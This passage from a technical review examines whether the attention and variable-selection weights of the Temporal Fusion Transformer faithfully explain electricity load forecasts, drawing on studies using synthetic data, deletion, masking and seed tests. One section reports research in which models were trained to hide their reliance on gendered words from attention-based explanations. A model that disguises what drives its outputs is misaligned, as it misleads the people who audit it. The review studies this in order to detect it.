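
$$\left\{\frac{1}{m_H}\sum_{h=1}^{m_H} A\!\left(QW_Q^{(h)},\,KW_K^{(h)}\right)\right\} V\,W_V\,W_H$$

where $W_H$ is the final matrix. Since every head now weighs the same values, averaging the outputs is the same as averaging the weights. In the example, the layer's output is exactly what one head with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would produce. The average is therefore the number by which the network really multiplies each hour's value. Lim and colleagues also gave TFT only one attention layer, to keep it explainable. A second layer would weigh vectors that the first had already blended.

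The change matters only with more than one head. The paper's tuning procedure resulted in four heads for electricity, traffic and retail, but one for stock-market volatility.

Vector size is less of a problem when interpreting attention weights than when interpreting variable selection weights. All time steps pass through the same layers with the same learned gains, so training cannot enlarge the vectors of a single time step and shrink its weight to compensate. However, like selection weights, attention weights have no sign or unit.

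### Patterns across a data set

Lim and colleagues collected the attention weights over each test set to find patterns that persist. They plotted the mean and percentiles for the first forecast step, and the means for the 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th steps where the horizon was long enough.

For electricity and traffic, the weights had clear peaks at daily intervals. For retail, the weights had a weaker weekly pattern and were highest for the last few days before the forecast. For volatility, the average weights were almost equal across the window of 252 trading days, at roughly 0.4% each. Lim and colleagues compared this to a moving average, which smooths out noise and could help with a series as random as volatility.

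They proposed using the attention patterns to improve models. If the weights peak at the start of the look-back window, a longer window may help. If they show a strong seasonal pattern, it may help to add an input that describes it. As with pruning, the way to test either change is to retrain the model and compare its error with the original's.

They also expected the patterns to build trust among experts, who could use them as a sanity check. This is a weaker use, because a chart with daily peaks will look right whether or not the forecast depends on the hours where the peaks fall.

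Averaging attention weights over many forecasts can also hide patterns in single forecasts. If each forecast puts most of its weight on a different day, the average is flat. The volatility model is an example, since its weights were far from equal in some periods.

### Measuring how unusual a pattern is

Lim and colleagues turned such changes into a number by comparing the attention pattern of each forecast with the average pattern for the same series. For two sets of weights $p$ and $q$, the distance is

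$$\kappa(p,q) = \sqrt{1-\sum_j \sqrt{p_j q_j}}$$

It is 0 when the patterns are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. TFT has a separate pattern for each step of the horizon, so they averaged over the steps:

$$\mathrm{dist}(t) = \frac{1}{\tau_{max}}\sum_{\tau=1}^{\tau_{max}} \kappa\bigl(\bar{\alpha}(\tau),\,\alpha(t,\tau)\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha(t,\tau)$ holds the weights for horizon $\tau$ in the forecast made at time $t$, $\bar{\alpha}(\tau)$ is their average over all forecasts, and $\tau_{max}$ is the number of steps in the horizon.

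Take a window of four steps whose average weights are uniform, and a forecast that puts most of its weight on the first step:

| Step | Average weight | Weight today | Square root of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.418 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.158 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.158 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.158 |

The last column sums to 0.893, and the square root of 1 − 0.893 is about 0.33. This is just above the 0.3 threshold that Lim and colleagues used to mark a significant regime change.

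For the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the distance peaked in periods of high volatility between 2001 and 2015, including the 2008 financial crisis. In calm periods the attention weights were about equal across the window, while in the crisis they concentrated on sharp changes in trend.

The attention pattern clearly changed with the state of the market, but this is weak evidence for using the distance as an alarm. The model's training data included this period, and the crisis is also obvious from volatility, which the model receives as an input. Lim and colleagues did not report how many events the alarm missed or how many false alarms it raised, and both figures are needed to judge it.

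The formula also ignores how far apart two time steps are. The distance is 0.52 whether the weights change from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 to 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 or to 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7. In an hourly load model, an attention peak that moves from 11:00 to 12:00 can produce the same distance as one that moves from Monday to Friday.

### A university building in Palermo

*Interpretable Short-Term Electric Load Forecasting* (Nicola, Ghione and colleagues, 2026) examines both kinds of weight in a TFT that forecasts the hourly load of the agriculture building at the University of Palermo. The team trained the model on three years of data and tested it on a fourth, with a look-back window of one week and a horizon of one day. The inputs were past load, six weather measurements, the month and the day of the week. TFT's average error was 7.40% of the load, against 9.87% for an LSTM and more than 13% for two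 other models.

Among the past inputs, load had the highest selection weight. Solar irradiance ranked first among the weather inputs. Nicola and colleagues then kept the calendar and removed the other inputs one at a time, starting with the lowest weight, and retrained the model after each removal. The error jumped only when they took out past load, rather than rising in proportion to the weight removed. They concluded that load and the calendar alone might do about as well as the full set. The selection weights were thus a good guide to the one indispensable input, but they made the weather data look more useful than it was.

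The attention weights peaked every day around 11:00 to 12:00, when the building's load and the sunlight are also near their highest. The peaks stayed at these hours for all four horizons that Nicola and colleagues plotted (6, 12, 18 and 24 hours ahead), rather than moving to the early morning for a 06:00 forecast or to the evening for an 18:00 forecast. They suggested that attention mainly helps to estimate the height of the daily peak.

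The model could also be using the midday peak in load and sunlight to find the time of day, which would explain the chart equally well. It had no hour-of-day input, and its training windows began at every hour, so it had to infer the time from other data, and the midday peak is a good marker. The attention weights cannot show whether the model uses those hours to estimate the size of the peak, to find the time of day, or both.

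When the team separated the forecasts by day of the week, the Sunday forecasts also gave most weight to the hours of ordinary working days and little to the previous weekend. The team inferred that the model works out the low weekend load from weekday data. An engineer would more likely forecast a Sunday from the Sunday before, so the explanation is somewhat implausible, but it may still be faithful. Testing this would require changing the weekday data and seeing how the Sunday forecast responds.

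Nicola and colleagues also computed the regime distance for each day of the test year. They set the threshold at 0.51, the 85th percentile, because it seemed to separate ordinary from unusual periods. With the threshold of 0.3 that Lim and colleagues used for the stock index, more than 15% of days would have counted as unusual, so the threshold has to be set separately for each model. The days above 0.51 mostly fell during the summer and winter breaks, two exam periods and public holidays.

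The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of it would be expected by chance. A threshold at the 85th percentile always marks 15% of the days, here about 54. The two breaks and two exam periods cover 75 of the 358 test days, so about a fifth of randomly chosen days would fall within them. The team judged the overlap by eye and did not count the matches.

The forecast with the largest distance was from the Christmas period, and nearly all its attention was on the few busy hours of 22, 23 and 28 December. The pattern changed because the recent load had changed. The model had no holiday input, so the distance could reflect a holiday only once low load appeared in the look-back window, too late for the first day's forecast.

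Adding a holiday flag helped more, reducing the number of public holidays with error above the yearly average from 32 to 15 out of 52. Three of the four years in this comparison were training years, so the improvement on new data may differ. Neither the selection weights nor the attention chart could have revealed the missing input, because they only divide weight among the data the model already has.

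### What the weights leave out

The most basic difficulty in reading attention weights hour by hour is that the LSTM has already mixed information from different hours. Suppose, for simplicity, that the LSTM keeps 80% of its running summary at each step and takes 20% from the new hour. If attention then puts a weight of 1 on 23:00, it draws 20% of its information from 23:00, 16% from 22:00 and 13% from 21:00. More than half comes from 20:00 or earlier, although the chart shows a single spike at 23:00. A real LSTM learns what to keep and what to drop, so the proportions vary, and the chart does not show them.

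Lim and colleagues included the LSTM because a value's meaning often depends on the values around it, as with a sudden drop. But for electricity, the loss of the median forecast fell when they replaced the LSTM with positional encoding, which only marks each step's place in the sequence. They suggested treating the choice as a setting to tune. For a grid operator, a model without the LSTM might be just as accurate, and easier to interpret because each vector would describe a single hour.

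The forecast can also bypass attention. TFT adds the output of the attention block to the vector that went into it from the LSTM:

$$\tilde{\psi} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\bigl(\tilde{\phi} + \mathrm{GLU}(\psi)\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ comes from the LSTM stage, and $\psi$ has passed through attention and a further processing layer. If the gates inside the GLU are close to zero, the forecast depends almost entirely on $\tilde{\phi}$. The attention weights still sum to 1, and a chart of them may look convincing even though attention has little effect on the forecast.

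Attention seems to matter on average, because the error rose when Lim and colleagues replaced its weights with fixed ones. But the gates depend on the input, so attention may matter a lot for one forecast and very little for the next. Software could record the gate values and display them next to the attention chart. Even then, a large gate value would show only that the attention block contributed something, and the block contains a second, smaller shortcut.

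The Palermo results indicate how much information these shortcuts can carry. Two forecast hours with the same attention weights receive the same blend of values, and the same matrix $W_H$ is then applied to both. $W_H$ therefore cannot alone produce the differences between forecast hours, as Nicola and colleagues supposed it did. To the extent that the attention patterns coincide, the difference between the 06:00 and 18:00 forecasts must come through the shortcuts around attention, which the chart does not show.

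A more practical problem is that the causal mask prevents each day's forecast from using known information about later days. Suppose an operator forecasts the week from 20 to 26 December. The holiday flags for 25 and 26 December are known in advance and would be useful for forecasting 23 December, because many firms wind down before Christmas. The mask prevents the forecast for 23 December from using those flags, and the LSTM can't carry them back because it runs forward in time.

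Hertel and colleagues reported large TFT errors before Christmas in their week-ahead forecasts for TransnetBW and attributed them to this restriction. They gave two reasons for TFT's higher overall error: this restriction and greater variation in its results between training runs. Their explanation fits the architecture, but measuring how much of the error the mask causes would require retraining TFT without it.

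The mask makes sense for observed inputs, whose future values the model must not use, but it also hides future calendar data that the operator already knows. A simple remedy is to add an input that counts the days until the next holiday, so that the inputs for 23 December already include this information. The zero weight on later hours is one of the few attention weights that an operator can interpret literally, because information from those hours cannot reach the earlier forecast.

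### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language-model researchers had begun to argue about attention weights before TFT appeared. Attention in these models assigns weights to words, and many papers had presented the words with high weights as the reason for a model's decision.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argue that if attention explains a model's predictions, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions. They mainly tested text classifiers and question-answering models that apply attention to the output of a bidirectional LSTM.

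For the first condition, they compared the ranking of words by attention with a ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average for film reviews was 0.37 with an LSTM and about 0.65 with a layer that processes each word separately. On posts about hockey and baseball, the same change of layer raised the average from about 0.1 to 0.65. In the LSTM models, attention agreed similarly weakly with the effect of removing words one by one.

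For the second condition, they kept a trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often had little effect on the prediction. Then, for each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the weights they found were almost as different from the originals as they could be. In one task on hospital records, however, a few words identified patients with diabetes, and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

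Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not ground truth either, and that a prediction might have several valid explanations. They also noted that the trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights they found.

A few months later, Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some of a model's own attention weights to zero instead of inventing new ones. They rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In models that weigh sentences, they compared deleting the highest weight with deleting a random one. In about 8 to 12% of cases, depending on the data set, only deleting the highest weight changed the decision. In 84 to 90% of cases, neither deletion did.

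They then deleted weights from the top of a ranking downwards until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few deletions. In every model that mixed information between words before attention, ranking by gradient beat ranking by attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it lost. With a recurrent network, they often had to delete a large share of the weights. They needed fewer deletions with a layer that combined only neighbouring words, and fewer still with no mixing. Without mixing, attention ranked importance about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

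In August 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the findings on weak correlation but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model learns its attention together with its other layers, so weights attached from outside do not represent anything the model would do. Jain and Wallace had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. A film review of 179 words has 179 weights but only one output score, so many combinations of weights should be expected to give the same score.

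"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The first retrained each model with equal weights on all words. This made almost no difference on two news data sets (on one, a standard accuracy score was 0.964 against 0.960), so the paper excluded them from the debate, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The second trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied little for short sentences from film reviews but a great deal for the records of patients without diabetes.

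The third test asked whether the weights carry information beyond the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simple network that processes each word separately. For the fourth, they trained complete models to match the original predictions while using attention as different as possible, and then gave the simple network those weights as well. Its scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

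| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple network in all four tasks, and the alternative weights were much worse in three. The original attention weights therefore contained real information about which words matter. However, other models made nearly the same predictions with different attention, although the differences were smaller than in Jain and Wallace's search. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation, but that anyone seeking the one faithful explanation should hesitate to rely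 on it.

Both papers found that the predictions do not determine the attention weights, so they disagreed less than their titles suggest. They differed over whether an explanation has to be the only possible one.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone could train a model to keep attention away from certain words while still using them. One model distinguished surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, partly by words such as "he" and "Ms". The training cut the share of attention on these words from about 50% to under 0.1%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Without the words, a model of the same type reached only 93.3%.

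Three graduate students who saw the original attention weights thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. When they saw the manipulated weights, they thought it had influenced none, and they rated the explanations almost as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for the original weights).

Pruthi and colleagues traced part of the effect to the recurrent layer. In a similar task that depended entirely on pronouns, they set the attention on the pronouns to zero after training. The LSTM still classified more than 99% of the texts correctly, because its recurrent layer had already copied the information into the vectors of neighbouring words. The accuracy of a model without a recurrent layer fell to about 50%.

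Later work on much larger language models repeats the same caution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined how a model responds when told not to use a certain word. The model's attention to the forbidden word and to "Do not" was almost the same whether it obeyed or failed. The paper describes attention weights as a "routing" signal that does not directly indicate which information the model uses.

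### Which arguments apply to forecasting

The text classifiers of 2019 resemble TFT more than they resemble today's language models, because most of them are a recurrent network followed by a single attention layer. The findings on recurrent mixing are therefore the ones that apply most directly to TFT. Three of the studies found that attention is less informative about the original inputs once a recurrent layer has processed them, and the standard TFT has such a layer. Its LSTM runs only forward, so the information in a vector comes from that hour or earlier ones, but the direction alone does not identify which hours.

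The argument about alternative weights also applies here, and for TFT it can be proved by counting. In the electricity model, the last forecast hour has 192 attention weights, which act on values with 40 components each. Keeping the weighted sum of these values unchanged imposes 40 conditions, and keeping the total of the weights at 1 imposes another. That leaves at least 151 independent ways to shift the weights slightly without changing the forecast. Many attention patterns are therefore compatible with the same forecast. This does not show that the actual pattern is arbitrary, because Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too: the trained model would not produce these alternative weights.

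Similar days add to the problem, as correlated inputs do in variable selection. If the load at noon was almost the same on Tuesday and Wednesday, attention weight can shift from one day to the other with little effect on the forecast. A chart of the weights is therefore better evidence that the model draws on midday hours than that it draws on Tuesday in particular.

A load forecast has no decision to flip, so the equivalent of Serrano and Smith's test is to delete the highest weights and measure the change in megawatts. We can't predict the size of that change from their results for classifiers, because a text about sport may contain ten sentences that each reveal the topic, whereas the last few hours before a cold spell may hold information found nowhere else in the window.

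Two of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests are easy to apply to a forecasting model. The first is to retrain TFT with equal attention weights, which would be especially informative for volatility, where the average weights are already nearly equal. Lim and colleagues instead tested fixed weights learned during training, which can still favour particular hours. The second is to compare attention across training runs. Nicola and colleagues trained TFT ten times to check that training was stable, but they presented attention patterns from only one model.

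Deliberate manipulation is unlikely to concern an operator that trains its own model. It matters more when a supplier provides both the model and the charts meant to justify it. The experiments of Pruthi and colleagues are relevant in both cases because ordinary training does not reward faithful attention weights. A low weight on some hours does not prove that the forecast does not depend on them. Researchers have since tested forecasting models directly, and those tests are better evidence than any analogy with language tasks.

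### Attention across variables

Some newer forecasting models apply attention to variables instead of time steps. The 2023 model iTransformer turns each variable's whole look-back window into a single vector, and attention weighs these vectors against each other. This produces a table with a weight for each pair of variables, such as how much the load vector takes from the temperature vector. SHAPformer, developed by Hertel and colleagues, instead applies attention first to the variables within each hour and then to the hours.

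Attention across variables suits inputs that influence each other, but most of the same problems remain. In iTransformer, a large weight on temperature cannot show which hours of the temperature series mattered, because the model merges the whole series into one vector. If the model has several attention layers, each variable's vector contains parts of the others after the first layer, so the attention weights in later layers no longer describe separate variables.

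## Tests of whether the weights reflect what drives the forecast

A test of TFT's weights needs something to compare them with. Researchers have generated data with known causes, deleted the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, changed attention weights inside a trained model, and retrained models to see whether an explanation stays the same. Most of these tests come from groups presenting their own model or method.

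### A load series with a known recipe

Hertel and colleagues wrote a recipe for artificial load data and generated 120,000 examples, each two weeks long. The models read the first week and forecast the second. For each example, the team:

1. drew a month, a starting weekday and hour, and a base load between −0.5 and 0.5, which the month shifted by at most 0.1
2. drew a daily load curve for working days and flatter versions of it for Saturdays and Sundays
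3. made each day a holiday with a probability of 10% and gave holidays the Sunday curve
4. multiplied the load by a slowly drifting factor that stood in for temperature
5. added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

The models also received two series of pure noise that had no connection to the load.

Because the team knew the recipe, it could apply SHAP to the recipe instead of to a trained model. In the SHAP formula, $f(S)$ became the average load that the recipe produced when the team fixed the inputs in $S$ and redrew the others 1,000 times. The team redrew only what the fixed inputs did not determine. For example, last week's load determines the shape of a working day, so fixing that load also fixed the shape. The team then summed the absolute SHAP values over many examples to get the true share of each input.

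Neither TFT's chart of past input weights nor its chart of future input weights resembled these shares, and no linear combination of the two did either. An analyst therefore cannot solve the problem of TFT's two separate totals by mixing the two charts in some proportion. TFT also gave weight to both noise series. Hertel and colleagues published the study in *Nature Communications* in 2026.

A softmax share is never exactly zero, so even noise inputs get some weight. TFT's typical error was 0.059, the same as that of a plain Transformer and not far above 0.05, the part of the load that no model can predict. Any effect of the noise inputs on the forecasts would have added to the error, so that effect was at most about 0.03, since $\sqrt{0.059^2-0.05^2}\approx 0.03$. A sizeable weight on these inputs would therefore be misleading, however TFT arrived at its forecasts.

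The result is harder to interpret for the useful inputs. Hertel and colleagues noted that their true shares describe the data, and that a model may learn a different way to produce the same forecast. Past load and the calendar overlap, because a model can get the time of day from the calendar or infer it from the pattern of last week's load. If TFT relied on the calendar for something the recipe attributes to past load, weights that accurately reflected this would still differ from the true shares.

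This is a real possibility, because SHAP had the same problem with the plain Transformer. A standard SHAP procedure and the team's own faster one both missed the true shares of past load, hour of day and day of week, and the faster one also gave importance to the noise. The team's own model, SHAPformer, came close for every input except the month. But it had an advantage, because the team had trained it to forecast from incomplete sets of inputs, which is also how they calculated the true shares. The experiment shows that TFT's charts are a poor guide to what drives the load, but it cannot establish how well they describe TFT.

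On the TransnetBW data, the plain Transformer and SHAPformer had almost the same error (263 and 266 MW) but differed in which inputs mattered most. Past load ranked first for SHAPformer, whereas in the plain Transformer SHAP gave it much less importance and put hour of day and day of week ahead of it. SHAP values can therefore test TFT's weights only if they come from the same trained TFT, and the team did not run SHAP on TFT.

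### Finding planted events

Zheng and colleagues set a more specific task, with events planted at known times. Each example had four series of 96 steps, and the models forecast the next 24. All the series had a level, a repeating daily shape and some irregular waves that had no effect on the future. About half also had a pulse, a six-step bump that affected the future. A good explanation should rank the pulse's steps above all others.

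The team scored each ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen step from a pulse ranks above a randomly chosen step from elsewhere. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In a second version of the data, the team added a weaker, noisier copy of the pulse elsewhere in the same series as a decoy. In a third version, they replaced the pulse with a gradual trend over 24 steps.

| Explanation | Pulse | Pulse with decoy | Trend |
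|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
| PatchDecomp | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 |
| Occlusion | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 |
| TFT | 0.549 | 0.493 | 0.515 |
| Random ranking | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.501 |

IB-Forecast is the team's own model, whose hard gates let through only a small selection of the data. PatchDecomp, another recent forecaster, computes its forecast as a sum of contributions from short stretches of data (patches). Occlusion is a post-hoc method that replaces one patch at a time and records how much the forecast changes. Here the team applied it to IB-Forecast.

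TFT's ranking was close to guessing in all three versions. The test changes no inputs, so unrealistic data can't explain the result. One likely cause is that the LSTM mixes information across time steps, so attention may pick up a pulse many steps after it occurred, and the explanation then points to the wrong time. Whatever the cause, the ranking would mislead an operator who wants to know which hours mattered.

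The test put TFT at a disadvantage in two ways. The data follow the structure of IB-Forecast, which removes the level and the daily shape before it selects anything. IB-Forecast also received each window's position in the daily cycle, while TFT had to infer it from the four cycles in the window. In addition, the test checks explanations against the pulses planted in the data, which TFT may never have learned to use. An explanation that ignored the pulses would then be faithful to the model, and one would need TFT's forecasting error on these data to rule this out.

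### Deleting the inputs that rank highest

A deletion test avoids the gap between data and model, because it measures how the trained model itself responds. Suppose an explanation selects a set of inputs $S$. Let $d(A)$ be the distance between the original forecast and the forecast that the model makes when only the inputs in $A$ keep their values and a neutral value replaces all others. Two measures follow:

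$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{d(\text{all except } S)}{d(\text{none})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{d(S)}{d(\text{none})}$$

Comprehensiveness measures how far the forecast moves when the selected inputs are deleted, and it should be high if those inputs matter. Sufficiency measures how far the forecast moves when only the selected inputs are kept, so it should be low if they are enough to produce the forecast. The score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

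In an invented example, a model forecasts 10.0 GW, and the explanation selects yesterday's load and the temperature forecast:

| Inputs that keep their values | Forecast | Distance from 10.0 GW |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9.0 GW | 1.0 |
| all except the two selected | 9.2 GW | 0.8 |
| only the two selected | 9.9 GW | 0.1 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.8, sufficiency is 0.1, and the score is 0.7.

An explanation can raise its score by selecting more inputs, and one that selects everything always scores 1. Zheng and colleagues saw this when they removed the limit on IB-Forecast's selection. The model selected all of its input and got a perfect score, which they called vacuous. In the main test, every explanation had to select as much data as IB-Forecast had selected for that window, which was 14–20% of the input on average.

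The team used three public data sets. ETTh1 and ETTm1 contain the oil temperature and six load measurements of an electrical transformer in China, at intervals of an hour and of 15 minutes. The third, Weather, has 21 measurements from a German weather station. For TFT, the importance of a value was its variable selection weight multiplied by the attention weight of its time step. The scores were:

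| Explanation | Model it explains | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | IB-Forecast | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| Built-in | DLinear | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.838 |
| Built-in | PatchDecomp | −0.211 | −0.165 | 0.408 |
| Built-in | TFT | −1.478 | −0.347 | 0.420 |
| Occlusion | IB-Forecast | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| TIMING | IB-Forecast | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.771 |
| Integrated gradients | IB-Forecast | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.768 |
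| Dynamask | IB-Forecast | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.389 |
| ExtremalMask | IB-Forecast | 0.292 | 0.148 | 0.260 |
| Random selection | IB-Forecast | −0.682 | −0.547 | −0.591 |

Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each value along a path from an average window to the actual one, and TIMING adapts this method to time series. Dynamask and ExtremalMask search for the best selection separately for each window.

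An explanation that is no better than chance can score well below zero. In a model that adds up contributions, a selection that accounts for a share $a$ of the influence has a comprehensiveness of $a$ and a sufficiency of $1-a$, so it scores $2a-1$. A random fifth of the data would therefore score about −0.6, which is close to the random scores in the table. Compared with those scores, TFT's explanations were clearly informative on Weather, slightly better than chance on ETTm1 and much worse than chance on ETTh1. The comparison is rough because the random selections were made for IB-Forecast rather than TFT.

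TFT's bad result on ETTh1 comes entirely from one of the two measures, sufficiency. Its score was 2.276, meaning that keeping only the highest-ranked values moved the forecast more than twice as far as deleting everything. Its comprehensiveness was 0.798, higher than DLinear's 0.588, so deleting the highest-ranked values did move the forecast a long way.

Unrealistic inputs could well explain such a figure. When the team deleted values from TFT's input, it replaced them with the average of the window. With only a seventh of the data kept, the input becomes a flat line with a few stretches of real load. TFT's training data contained nothing like this, and its LSTM may respond to the jumps. For IB-Forecast, the team filled the gaps with the daily pattern the model had learned, which the model also uses wherever one of its gates is closed. The
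test inputs were therefore more familiar to IB-Forecast than to TFT. Filling the gaps with load from similar days would be fairer to TFT.

Another weakness of the score is that it favours models that rely on few inputs, as IB-Forecast was trained to do. DLinear forecasts with a weighted sum of past values, so its attributions are exact and cannot be improved. It still scored only 0.387 on ETTh1. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to influence being spread across the whole window. As an extreme case, suppose that ten inputs contribute equally to a forecast. An exact explanation that may select only two of them gets a comprehensiveness of 0.2, a sufficiency of 0.8 and a score of −0.6, the same as a random selection would get.

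However, spread-out influence cannot explain TFT's result on ETTh1. It would have lowered comprehensiveness, which was high, and it could not push the score below −1 in a model that adds up contributions. More plausibly, TFT's highest-ranked values matter to its forecasts, but only in combination with the rest of the window, and the test broke up the window in a way TFT could not handle.

The team had an interest in the outcome because it was testing a competitor of its own model, though it tuned TFT on each data set in the same way as IB-Forecast. The data sets have no static inputs or inputs known in advance, so the team left out the parts of TFT that process them. It also multiplied two kinds of weights that Lim and colleagues had presented separately. A grid operator's TFT, which takes inputs such as the hour of day and a holiday flag, might score better or worse. The results are good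 reason to distrust TFT's weights until someone has tested them on the model in question, but they do not measure how unfaithful TFT is in general.

Li and colleagues ran a deletion test on attention alone, using MOMENT, a large pretrained forecasting model. They replaced the past time steps with the most attention by the average of the data set. A forecast step passed if its forecast changed enough, and by a clear margin more than after replacing random or low-ranked time steps. They used ETTh1, Weather, and series of exchange rates and influenza cases:

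| Ranking of past time steps | ETTh1 | Exchange rates | Influenza | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 21.8% | 13.3% | 15.6% | 54.2% |
| Random | 13.9% | 17.3% | 17.0% | 7.4% |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1% | 67.6% | 44.4% | 64.8% |

Attention did no better than a random ranking on two of the four data sets. When Li and colleagues deleted progressively more steps, removing those with the lowest attention changed the forecast more than removing those with the highest on three data sets, though the difference on Weather was very small. MOMENT stacks many attention layers, so its weights are harder to trace back to the input than those of TFT's single layer. Li and colleagues were also promoting their own method, but TimeSHAP, which was not theirs, passed far more often than attention on the same model, so the test was possible to pass.

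### Masking attention weights

Another test changes the weights inside the model without changing the data, as the earlier studies of text classifiers did. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) reported a positive result from such a test on CVTA, their model for forecasting the next measurements of intensive-care patients. These patients' records are irregular. A monitor may record the heart rate every few minutes, for example, while the hospital measures lactate, a marker of oxygen shortage, only every few hours. For each variable, CVTA keeps the latest value, the time since that measurement and the recent slope. It then uses attention to weigh the variables against each other.

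Joshi and Hauskrecht tested attention weights on hospital records with 37 variables. For each forecast, they set the three highest weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and measured the change in squared error. They repeated this with the three lowest weights. Zeroing the highest weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, from about 0.0023 to about 0.044, a roughly nineteenfold increase. Zeroing the lowest weights lowered it by only 0.00001. The effect of zeroing the highest weights varied widely between variables. The error rose by a factor of about 130 for oxygen saturation but by only 19% for troponin I, a marker of heart damage. Joshi and Hauskrecht concluded that the attention weights are faithful.

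CVTA's attention is easier to interpret than TFT's in two respects. First, it has no recurrent layer before the attention, so each vector describes a single variable and a weight on heart rate applies only to heart rate. Second, the attention scores depend only on the variable to be forecast and on when each variable was last measured, so a measured value cannot influence the forecast by shifting weight between other variables, as a holiday flag can in TFT.

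The same property limits what the weights can explain. Joshi and Hauskrecht discuss a patient with dangerously high lactate, for whom CVTA gave high weights to bicarbonate, lactate itself and breathing rate. They connect these weights to the way the body compensates for excess acid. But a patient with normal readings, measured at the same times, would have had the same weights. The weights reflect which variables generally help to forecast lactate and how recent the measurements are, so they cannot show what was unusual about this patient.

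Arithmetic also explains part of the difference in error between masking the highest weights and masking the lowest. Removing a weight close to zero barely changes the weighted sum, whether or not the model needs the variable elsewhere. In the lactate example, the three highest weights add up to 0.495. Masking them removes about half of the total weight and nearly doubles each remaining weight, so the later layers receive a mixture unlike anything in training. This would cause a large rise in error in almost any model that depends on its attention layer.

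The test shows that CVTA depends on its attention layer and that the variables at the bottom of the ranking contribute almost nothing through it. It provides little information about the 31 variables in between, and it lacks a comparison with three randomly chosen variables, similar to the one Serrano and Smith included. Joshi and Hauskrecht also measured the change in error, averaged over all forecasts. The average is very precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0415 to 0.0420, because there were many forecasts, but this precision does not apply to any single forecast.

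Repeating the test on TFT would mean masking hours instead of variables, and the result would be harder to interpret. If masking 18:00 barely changes the forecast, the load at 18:00 may be irrelevant, or it may still reach the forecast through the LSTM's vectors for later hours or through the shortcut around attention. Telling these cases apart would also require replacing the load at 18:00 in the input.

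### Retraining the model

Neural networks start training from random numbers, which are determined by a setting called the seed. Two models with different seeds can forecast equally well and still produce different explanations. A grid operator that retrains its model every month may therefore see the importance chart change even when nothing in the region has changed.

The test is to train the same model with, say, ten seeds, rank the inputs by weight in each run, and compare the rankings. A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of input $i$, and there are $n$ inputs without ties, then

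$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. If past load ranks first and hour of day second in one run, the two swap places in another, and the other two inputs keep their ranks, then $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. With only four inputs, a random ranking reaches 0.8 or more one time in six, so 0.8 is weak evidence of agreement. The measure becomes useful with more inputs or with many runs.

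Madhyastha and Jain's *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019), published the same year TFT appeared, found that changing a language model's seed can make its explanations inconsistent, whether they come from attention, gradients or LIME. More recently, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) described an explainer that breaks a medical time-series model's internal signals into separate concepts and selects the ones that matter for each patient. Retraining the selecting part with five seeds produced importance rankings that agreed well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87. When the whole explainer was retrained with three seeds, 77% of the matched concepts shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% for random matches. These results show that the explainer is fairly stable when the underlying model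 stays the same, but they don't test weights like TFT's, which are part of the forecasting model and change along with it.

For TFT, two of the studies above offer indirect evidence. In the TransnetBW test, TFT's error had a standard deviation of 50 MW over five training runs, compared with 9 MW for the plain Transformer. Runs that differ so much in accuracy have probably learned to use the inputs differently. In the test with planted pulses, TFT's score varied by 0.059 over three runs, IB-Forecast's by 0.003 and PatchDecomp's by 0.002. This score does concern the explanations, but it measures how well they located the pulses, and two runs can get the same score with different rankings.

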